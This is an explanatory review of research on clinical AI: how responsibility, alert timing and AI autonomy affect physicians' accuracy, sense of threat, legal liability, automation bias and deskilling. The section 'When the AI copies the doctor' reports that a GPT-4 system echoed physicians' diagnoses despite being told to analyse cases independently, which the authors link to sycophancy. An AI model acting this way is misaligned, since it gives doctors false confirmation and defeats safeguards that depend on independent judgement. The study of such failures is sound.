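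None of these effects is large in practice. Average threat was only 1.9 out of 5, so another third of a point would still leave most people disagreeing that the system threatened them. The full model, which includes the three features plus trust, age, sex and openness to new technology, explains about 7% of the variation in threat. When Ackerhans compared all eight versions at once, the differences in threat were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Most participants were students who had not yet carried legal responsibility for a patient, and nothing went wrong for the patient on the screen.

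In all eight versions of the experiment, the software only advised, so the results can't show whether having the final say reduces threat. They do suggest that having to validate the AI's output, a duty that can come with the final say, can increase it. Ackerhans recommends that hospitals present AI output as advice that a human can overrule, and avoid making individual clinicians validate it wherever possible. The experiment provides some support for the second recommendation but didn't test the first.

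### Telling physicians who answers for the diagnosis

Researchers can also assign responsibility by stating it outright. Liu and Wu (2026) did this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with licensed hospital physicians on a Chinese research platform. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups. After they excluded nine who failed attention checks, each group had 24.

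The physicians worked through ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they made a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing a diagnosis and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physicians moved on. If not, the system asked whether they wanted to change theirs. Physicians in every group made the final diagnosis, so they all had the same authority.

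The groups differed in what the system told them about responsibility. It told one group that they had full responsibility and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. In a third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", a cue about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed, before the physician settled on a final answer. The control group received no intervention.

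| Stated responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The last column measures calibration, or how well confidence matches performance, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are too low to be averages of the gap in each case, so they probably compare a physician's average confidence with the share of cases the physician got right. A score of 0.15 would then describe, for example, someone who is right 60% of the time and feels about 75% sure.

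Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no difference to accuracy (P = .93) and no reliable difference to calibration. Most physicians probably assume they bear it anyway. This arrangement is the closest to what hospitals usually offer, and the result gives no reason to think that reminding doctors of their liability makes them more careful.

Physicians who shared responsibility equally got about one fewer case in ten right than the control group, though this difference could be due to chance (P = .07). Their calibration was clearly worse (P < .001). Liu and Wu suggest that people check less when they feel someone else is also answerable, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

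The dynamic group got about 12 percentage points more cases right than the control group (95% confidence interval about 4 to 21) and had the best calibration of the four groups. The initial diagnoses didn't differ reliably between groups, so the gains came after the physicians saw the AI's answer. Liu and Wu's explanation is that the cue made physicians check the evidence at the one moment when checking could change the outcome. Reminding physicians that they are responsible for the diagnosis is more useful when they are about to accept or overrule the AI's answer than before they start.

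Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. The equal group had the worst results and the dynamic group the best, so relying more on AI isn't good or bad in itself. Both groups also reported less mental effort and better collaboration, and took less credit for the diagnoses. The physicians who shared responsibility equally therefore felt comfortable working with the AI even though they were doing badly.

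The experiment was limited because nobody could sue these physicians and the patient cases came from an examination. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors may start to ignore the cues if they see them every day. The study measured neither identity threat nor fear of replacement. The closest measure was the question about credit, but a physician who gives the AI some of the credit may feel relieved to have had help or may feel less of a diagnostician, and the answers are consistent with both.

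Both experiments attach responsibility to a particular moment in the doctor's work. Ackerhans found that this can make people feel more threatened, and Liu and Wu found that it can improve decisions, but neither study measured both. The safest way to give doctors the final decision might therefore be one that they dislike. A cue that appears only when the doctor and the AI disagree may bother doctors less than having to sign every alert, but neither study compared the two.

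### The clinician as "liability sink"

Outside experiments, responsibility has legal consequences. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws heat away from a machine. They fear that clinicians will absorb the blame for errors in systems they didn't design and can't inspect. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared among his competing interests that he is "a potential liability sink".

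Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and allows for that person to be held legally accountable for it. In practice, the doctor can either accept the AI's recommendation or replace it. Lawton and colleagues give the example of software that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for people from some ethnic backgrounds, and may begin to doubt their own sound judgment because the software recommends something else. The doctor then has less control over the decision than it appears, but is just as responsible for it.

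Developers have a commercial reason to promise that doctors will make the final decision, in addition to reassuring them. According to Lawton and colleagues, a product that counts as support for a clinician reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that counts as diagnostic.

The law in England and Wales adds to the imbalance. A patient who is harmed can claim that the clinician was negligent or that the product was defective. A product claim is slow and expensive because the patient has to prove what was wrong with an opaque system. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs such claims, also appears not to treat software without hardware as a product, so the clinician is easier to sue. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, likewise think that clinicians would probably be solely negligent in law for harm caused by a software defect.

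Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes how having the final decision puts doctors in a bind. If a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient does badly, a lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored a correct recommendation. A doctor who follows bad advice is the obvious person to sue. In one of the paper's two invented cases, an AI finds nothing abnormal on a man's chest X-ray. The radiologist, reassured, reports nothing that needs another scan, and six months later the man has incurable lung cancer. The radiologist had complete authority over the report, but seeing the AI's result first may have made the error more likely. Medical Protection provides legal help and indemnity to doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but that doesn't undermine its description of the bind.

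A licence that gives doctors the final decision can also protect an AI tool's developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that suppliers elsewhere also write contracts that limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform.

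In interviews about AI in psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one physician asked how to defend an AI-supported decision in court. Another said that if a psychiatrist left a suicide risk assessment to a machine and the patient died, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be blamed.

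### Whether the worry is justified

One reply is that clinicians rarely pay damages themselves, because under vicarious liability an employer has to compensate the patient for an employee's negligence. NHS Resolution, which runs the indemnity schemes for the health service in England, confirmed in guidance updated in September 2026 that the schemes cover care involving AI. Staff are covered even if their employer hasn't approved how they use AI, as long as they use it in the course of their job. The schemes don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. According to the guidance, claims against the hospital are also far more likely than claims against developers.

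Having the employer pay damages addresses the financial worry but leaves many other concerns. The employer pays only because a court or settlement treats the employee as having been at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper that considers the argument that employers will pay, points out that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally whoever pays for it. It adds that developers have little incentive to improve a system beyond what profit requires if they never bear the cost of its errors. The harm to the clinician matters most for the question of threat, because a doctor whose professional standing suffers after a mistake gets little comfort from the hospital's insurance.

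Another reply is that whoever makes the final decision should answer for it, much as a senior doctor answers for acting on a junior's report. That seems fair when the doctor could have caught the error. A doctor who misses an obvious allergy because the software missed it has failed at part of the job. The reply is much weaker when the error lies in data the doctor never saw. The AMA worries about this second case, for example when software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot check.

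It is also unclear how often courts will blame the clinician. Medical Protection's cases are hypothetical, and it says that claims from the recent growth in AI may take years to appear. NHS Resolution notes that no court decision has yet settled what standard of care applies when clinicians use AI. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who sees American courts increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. In September 2026, a British government commission asked for clearer rules on what health professionals are responsible for when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*).

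The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product and bars companies from limiting their liability by contract. Where a case is too technical for the patient to prove a defect, courts may presume one if it is probable. Great Britain doesn't have to follow the directive, but Medical Protection wants it to adopt similar rules. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and use is beyond their control. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended, and for hospitals to be responsible for errors when they require staff to use a particular product.

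### Responsibility as job protection

Responsibility might ease clinicians' fear of replacement even while it makes their work feel worse. If the law requires a person to answer for each decision, a hospital has to keep someone in that role. A doctor who resents signing sepsis plans all day may still be glad that only a doctor can sign them. Job insecurity would then fall while identity threat rose, so a study would need to measure both.

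The protection is limited because one doctor can sign for many patients. It may also weaken as liability moves to developers. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the developer be liable for an autonomous tool that the hospital uses correctly, and the clinician be liable when the tool only assists. If courts adopt something like this, physicians will have to choose between tools that leave them with both the final decision and the liability, and tools that relieve them of liability but reduce the need for them. The AMA's proposals are meant to avoid this by protecting physicians without removing them from the decision. It is not known whether physicians themselves see a connection between liability and job security. Neither Ackerhans nor Liu and Wu asked their participants about it.

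Lawton and colleagues would rather have the AI make predictions than recommendations. In their version of the diabetes example, the software predicts how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient use those predictions to choose. The doctor would still be liable for the decision, but would understand it and have made it, and Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would accept liability much more readily on those terms. Ackerhans's explanations partially test this idea, since they also gave people more to reason with, and they did not reduce threat overall. But those participants received the patient data along with the software's verdict, which Lawton and colleagues want to remove.

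## Who speaks first, and what the AI offers

Lawton and colleagues want to change what the software offers the doctor. Hospitals also choose when the software offers it, and the timing affects how much of the judgement is the doctor's own.

The software could show the sepsis alert for the woman with the catheter before the ward doctor records a judgement, as a first opinion, or afterwards, as a second opinion. In a third, simultaneous design, the output stays on the screen while the doctor works. Colonoscopy software does this, marking possible growths on the live video while the endoscopist looks for them.

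### How an early answer pulls on later ones

The order matters because of anchoring, a bias that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who start from a number or answer tend to adjust too little from it. A doctor who reads "sepsis" first may notice the signs that fit, such as the slight fever, and give less weight to those that don't. But a doctor who first writes "ordinary fever after surgery" has an anchor too, and may look for reasons to dismiss a high score. A second-opinion design makes the doctor's own answer the anchor instead of the machine's.

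*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which time pressure seemed to anchor people more strongly to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. When short of time, people who saw an AI prediction at the start had more trouble moving away from a wrong one, and people who answered first were less likely to accept the AI's advice. None of these participants were experts in the tasks. The review also finds that making people commit to a provisional answer can lower their acceptance of AI advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, and that users find such systems less useful.

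### A trial of AI first against AI second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Its 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, with instructions to work as a collaborator.

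The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's analysis, and had to keep or revise what they had written. The system could also show either group a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

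Physicians scored 85% on average with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The 75% comparison score without AI came from the second group's answers before they saw the AI's. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (P = .026, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. These decisions account for 4 of the 19 marks in each case, so the advantage is about a third of a mark.

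The paper gives two scores for the AI working alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% is probably the median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, rounded up. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison. That score did not differ reliably from the scores of physicians who had the AI's help.

The AI-first group's advantage doesn't show that those physicians reasoned better, because the AI was good at these cases and a physician who copied its answers would have done well. The trial didn't record what the AI-first physicians would have answered alone, so it can't separate their judgement from the AI's. It did score the second-opinion group both before and after they saw the AI's analysis. Their score on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Of the two designs, only the second can give a hospital evidence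 that its doctors are still making judgements.

Physicians took about a minute longer per case when the AI came second, but this difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

Physicians liked the system in either order. The share open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% before the session to 99% after, or about five more people out of 70. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. These physicians volunteered for a study of AI, and most already used generative AI at least once a month, so many probably held favourable views from the start.

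The survey covered enjoyment, collaboration, confidence and willingness to use the tool. It had no questions about whether physicians felt threatened, replaceable or less in control. Approval was also so high in both groups that a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

The transcripts contain one hint that order affects how physicians see the software. Those who answered first more often thanked it or praised its ideas, saying things like "Yes, that is a great thought". They may have felt more like doctors weighing a colleague's suggestion. The evidence is weak, though, because Everett and colleagues devised the categories for this analysis after the sessions.

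### When the AI copies the doctor

The AI also anchored on the physician's answers, although it was instructed to analyse each case before considering them. Everett and colleagues compared 29 second-opinion cases with 29 matched cases in which the AI had seen no answers. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the matched cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

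Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training that rewards answers people rate highly may be part of the cause, since people often prefer agreement.

A second opinion of this kind partly repeats the doctor's own answer. If the ward doctor types "ordinary fever after surgery" and the software returns the same diagnosis, the doctor will feel more confident without having learned much. This repetition would also defeat safeguards that depend on disagreement, such as the accountability cue in Liu and Wu's experiment. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the software analyse the case without access to the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

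### Changing a decision without crediting the AI

Even when doctors judge first, AI can change their decisions more than they report. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, gave 420 American primary care physicians a written case about a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral, saw a randomly assigned recommendation for or against it from an invented AI tool, and then made a final decision. They also said whether they would have decided differently without the AI.

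| Physician's first judgement | AI's recommendation | Changed the decision | Would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | Treat or refer | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Not a good candidate | Don't treat or refer | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Good candidate | Don't treat or refer | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| Good candidate | Treat or refer | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Two-thirds of the physicians in the top row gave up their own judgement. But 18% of those who began with the same view changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, so the difference of about 48 percentage points is a better estimate of the AI's influence.

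Only 27% of the physicians in the top row said the AI had made a difference. At least 40% of the group must therefore have switched to the AI's answer and still said they would have decided the same way without it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians either didn't notice the influence or were reluctant to admit it, perhaps because they worried about liability.

When the physicians favoured treatment and the AI advised against it, only about a fifth changed their decision. Ryan and colleagues suspect that rejecting an explicit recommendation to act feels riskier, both for the patient and legally, than rejecting advice against treatment. How much the physicians read about the AI made no difference.

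The study measured whether decisions changed, not whether they improved, and its analysis doesn't cover threat or fear of replacement. But it does show a weakness in questionnaires about autonomy, because a doctor who doesn't notice the software's influence will disagree that it "will decrease my control over clinical decisions" and will score as unthreatened.

### Information or a recommendation

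A hospital could try to protect the doctor's judgement by withholding the AI's recommendation, as Lawton and colleagues propose. Mastrianni and colleagues tested a version of this for emergencies, where doctors have little time to reason. Their 35 participants, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, watched 12 short simulated cases of injured children against a countdown clock and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

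In some cases, participants had no AI support. In others, a display gathered findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the rest, the display also gave risk predictions and recommendations at the end. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone gave a smaller improvement that could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison of the two was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations to information helps.

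The recommendations may also have helped less than the main result suggests. In about a third of the decisions, participants had answered and moved on before a recommendation appeared. Final answers given while participants were still listening to the case were right 64% of the time with the recommendation display and 55% with the information display, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap could arise because the count excludes wrong answers that people later corrected, and chance may explain part of it.

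Eighteen participants said they had considered the AI's recommendations, and 12 had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even if it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found disagreement with the AI "discomfiting".

Several participants worried that they wouldn't really be free to ignore the advice, because going against it might make their team distrust them or have legal consequences. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says", assuming it had learned from the best standards. Another resident thought ignoring it would be hard but possible, since physicians already overrule test results. Everyone in the experiment had the same formal right to decide, but using it may be riskier for a junior doctor.

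Information caused fewer worries. The resident who feared contradicting the AI expected a summary of findings to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that this confidence is risky, because a display can draw attention to the wrong finding or leave out something that nobody has measured yet. Clinicians may accept information more calmly partly because they check it less. These comments are the study's only evidence on autonomy, because it didn't measure identity threat or fear of replacement.

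A doctor can accept part of an AI recommendation instead of taking or rejecting all of it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians treat sepsis in real patient cases with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, others accepted at least part of it every time, and a third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole.

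The remaining clinicians did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, following some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying others. For example, a clinician might give the suggested fluids but hold off on the vasopressor. This leaves much more of the judgement to the clinician than a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject". Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI but didn't seem to change how often they followed it.

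Patients may also care what kind of help their doctor gets from AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people reading about a consultation rated it lower on measures of trust when the AI offered a diagnosis than when it only described findings. Some volunteered that they would rather the physician formed a view before consulting the AI. The study didn't ask physicians how they felt, but doctors who expect this reaction have another reason to prefer AI that gives information or a second opinion.

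### How the last word can become nominal

A doctor who keeps the right to overrule the software can still lose the ability to tell when to do so. Automation bias is the faster way this happens. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI and were free to disregard. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

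Software can also mislead clinicians when it misses something. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. Both experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so they show that AI can mislead experts but not how often it does so in practice.

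Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether AI has misled them. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice, and made the final decision themselves. When the advice was wrong, the share they diagnosed correctly fell by 24 percentage points, but their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

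Advice from colleagues can have the same effect. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or from another person. Making the final decision therefore did not guarantee independent judgement even before AI. Software differs mainly in scale, since it can advise on every patient and repeat the same error across a whole hospital.

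Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those who received advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to demonstrate. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, who studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that a higher rate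 lowers patients' risk of later bowel cancer and death.

Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 of these. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists had full authority over every procedure in both periods. If the software caused the drop, having the final decision didn't protect their skill.

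It is uncertain whether exposure to AI caused the drop in detection, because the study compared two periods without randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI. A trend over time, a seasonal effect or a different mix of patients could have contributed. Patient mix matters a great deal because, according to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, while exposure to AI was associated with odds about 31% lower. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

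In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection, and three months is too short to show whether a loss would last. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI.

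If the loss of skill is real, it would weaken the case for keeping a clinician in charge. Hospitals justify leaving the final decision to doctors partly by saying that doctors can catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who detects less without the software is less able to catch those mistakes, and has more reason to fear that a hospital will eventually stop paying doctors to look for them.

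## When the AI decides more and the clinician less

Physicians performed better with a more autonomous AI and were more inclined to use it, according to *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Autonomy on Physicians Work Outcomes in Healthcare* (Grüning, Henkenjohann and colleagues, 2025). They diagnosed cases and wrote reports with an AI that explained its output. The study was a "lab-in-the-field" experiment, which applies the controlled comparisons of a laboratory to professionals doing their usual tasks. It seems to be the only experiment that has directly tested whether clinicians are less willing to use a system that takes over more of the decision. They should be less willing if having the last word is what makes AI acceptable to them, but the experiment found the opposite.

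Grüning and colleagues conclude that giving physicians less autonomy could lead to better work and better care. Their result suggests that physicians don't always reject software that leaves them less control. It is weaker evidence about fear of replacement, since the Taiwanese physicians who found their hospital's AI reliable tended to feel less secure in their jobs.

The experiment may originally have been intended to measure something closer to threat. In a 2023 plan, Grüning and colleagues said they would examine how the balance of power between AI and physicians affects technostress, the positive or negative stress people feel when working with technology. The main results from 2025 concern performance and intention to use.

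Another related experiment, *A Field Experiment on AI-Assisted Physicians*, used a healthcare platform to vary whether an assistant ran on machine learning and whether physicians knew about it. It recorded how many physicians adopted the assistant and when, but didn't vary who decides. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI with more or less authority and reported how replaceable they felt. Most research on AI with more authority measures accuracy and workload.

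### How selective deferral divides the cases

Breast screening offers the clearest examples of selective deferral, because radiologists read huge numbers of mammograms and most are normal.

The software scores each mammogram, and someone chooses a cutoff. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such arrangements, describes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues with the product Transpara. Examinations that scored 3 or less counted as negative without any human reading, and two radiologists read those that scored between 3 and 9.99. Dahlblom's team chose the cutoff of 3 in advance because it would remove about half of the examinations from human reading.

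A second cutoff can let the software decide the highest-risk cases as well as the lowest-risk ones. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which the software cleared normal examinations, recalled patients with suspicious ones for more tests, and left those of moderate risk to radiologists. The radiologists' workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, while the system found about as many cancers as radiologists did.

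Other designs use the software's confidence instead of the patient's risk to decide which cases go to a clinician. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes CoDoC, in which one model reads an image and a second uses the first's confidence score to decide whether to accept the reading or send the image to a clinician. In tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, CoDoC raised fewer false alarms and needed fewer human readings than workflows with only human readers.

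*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested a design in which a radiologist reads every mammogram and the software acts as the second reader. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second radiologist reads the case.

Designs that save about the same amount of work can divide authority between software and clinicians very differently. Suppose 1,000 women would normally get two readings each, or 2,000 in total. If the software clears 500 women and two radiologists read each of the others, the radiologists do 1,000 readings, but no radiologist sees the mammograms of the 500 women the software cleared. If the software instead replaces one of the two readers for everyone, the radiologists do 1,000 readings plus an extra one for each disagreement, and a radiologist sees every woman's mammograms. Only the second design is compatible with a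 promise that a clinician will look at every case.

Large trials have cut workload by this much without removing the radiologist. According to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), AI-supported single reading in the MASAI trial matched standard double reading and cut the screen-reading workload by 44%. In a British trial where AI replaced the second reader, performance was also equivalent and human reading fell by 46%. A radiologist remained accountable in both trials, so neither supports letting AI report alone.

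AI can do almost half of the reading, which might reasonably worry radiologists, but the threat to their jobs is smaller than that figure suggests. Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and reading screening mammograms is only part of a breast radiologist's work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would have a low to moderate effect on the total workload at Norwegian breast centres, where a screening examination takes 30 to 60 seconds to read and radiologists also diagnose women with symptoms.

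It also matters whose reading the AI replaces. A Danish study simulated several arrangements on more than 249,000 mammograms. According to *AI as a second reader in mammography*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), replacing the first reader with AI cut readings by 48.8% and found as many cancers as before. Replacing the second reader saved almost as many readings but slightly reduced sensitivity, by 1.5%. The paper itself, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, says this was likely because the second readers were more experienced and more accurate. The safest approach would therefore be to keep the senior radiologists and automate the juniors' reading, but juniors would then have fewer chances to gain the experience they need to become senior.

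### What it is like to receive the remaining cases

A clinician who gets only the cases the AI passes on has real authority over them, and they should be the cases where human judgement matters most. That could feel like a promotion, but it could also mean a day of only hard cases that the clinician knows the software couldn't settle.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians respond to this news. They asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real records. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or a combination, and each disease needs a different treatment. The AI gave a score for each disease.

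Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, the software hid the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians made every decision in both groups, so this is a milder arrangement than letting the AI decide cases. The results below cover the diseases for which the software would have hidden its score.

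| | No AI | AI showed its wrong scores | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Hiding the wrong scores stopped clinicians from giving unneeded treatments but didn't stop them from missing needed ones. If the message had only returned the decision to the clinicians, the last column would match the first. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although every participant in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The diseases with scores may also have come to mind more easily.

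The overall difference in accuracy between the first and last columns could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this difference, and the clinicians who had used it also included more physicians and older clinicians. Clinicians found the cases slightly harder when the AI deferred. The study didn't measure threat or autonomy.

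Of the 136 American prescribers surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto*, 67.4% would not permit AI agents to prescribe unless low confidence triggered a clinician's review. They thought an agent with a well-calibrated confidence score would be safer than one that never passes cases on, but an agent with a badly calibrated score would be less safe because it would pass on the wrong cases.

The prescribers disagreed about who should set the threshold. Almost 60% chose some kind of regulator or independent board, and only 5.3% chose the AI company.

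They also wanted the screen to show different things depending on why the AI was unsure. If the medical evidence favoured no single treatment, 71% wanted to see the competing options. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, the largest group (46.9%) wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. Leaving out the recommendation is a sensible guard against automation bias, but it resembles the condition in which Jabbour's clinicians missed more treatments. A screen that withholds a recommendation may also need to warn the doctor that the disease is still possible.

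In a 2022 experiment, breast radiologists choosing between hypothetical tools tended to prefer software that showed its marks only after they had finished their own review, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*. One respondent to a survey in *Receptivity of an AI Cognitive Assistant by the Radiology Community* (2020) found it more rewarding for radiologists to read first and then check what they might have missed. The respondent said that radiologists who only checked the machine for mistakes would ignore it more easily and become "demoralized".

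This was one comment, made before AI was common in radiology departments, but the demoralised radiologist it describes would still have the last word.

It is also not always clear how carefully clinicians should check the AI's work when they make the final decision. Hogberg and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, received answers from 47 of Sweden's 105 breast radiologists, 25 of whom said they would trust AI assessments to a high or fairly high degree. The study found no clear account of what kind of scrutiny the profession expected radiologists to apply.

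### Overseeing an AI that takes the history

An AI can also take over the first part of a consultation and leave the final decision to a physician. Google has tested this with its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which talks to patients by text.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, and a second program checked each message and removed any individual medical advice. AMIE then drafted a clinical note with a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care physician read these alongside the transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. In comparison groups, early-career physicians or a mix of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did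 AMIE's part under the same rules.

The 20 supervising physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. They reported a better experience when AMIE had taken the history than when early-career physicians had. They also reported a better experience with AMIE than with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but that difference could be due to chance. Supervising AMIE took about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation.

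The supervisors preferred AMIE's notes without knowing whether a person or a machine had taken the history, so their preference doesn't show that physicians like overseeing AI. A physician who knew that software was doing the interviews might feel differently about an equally good note.

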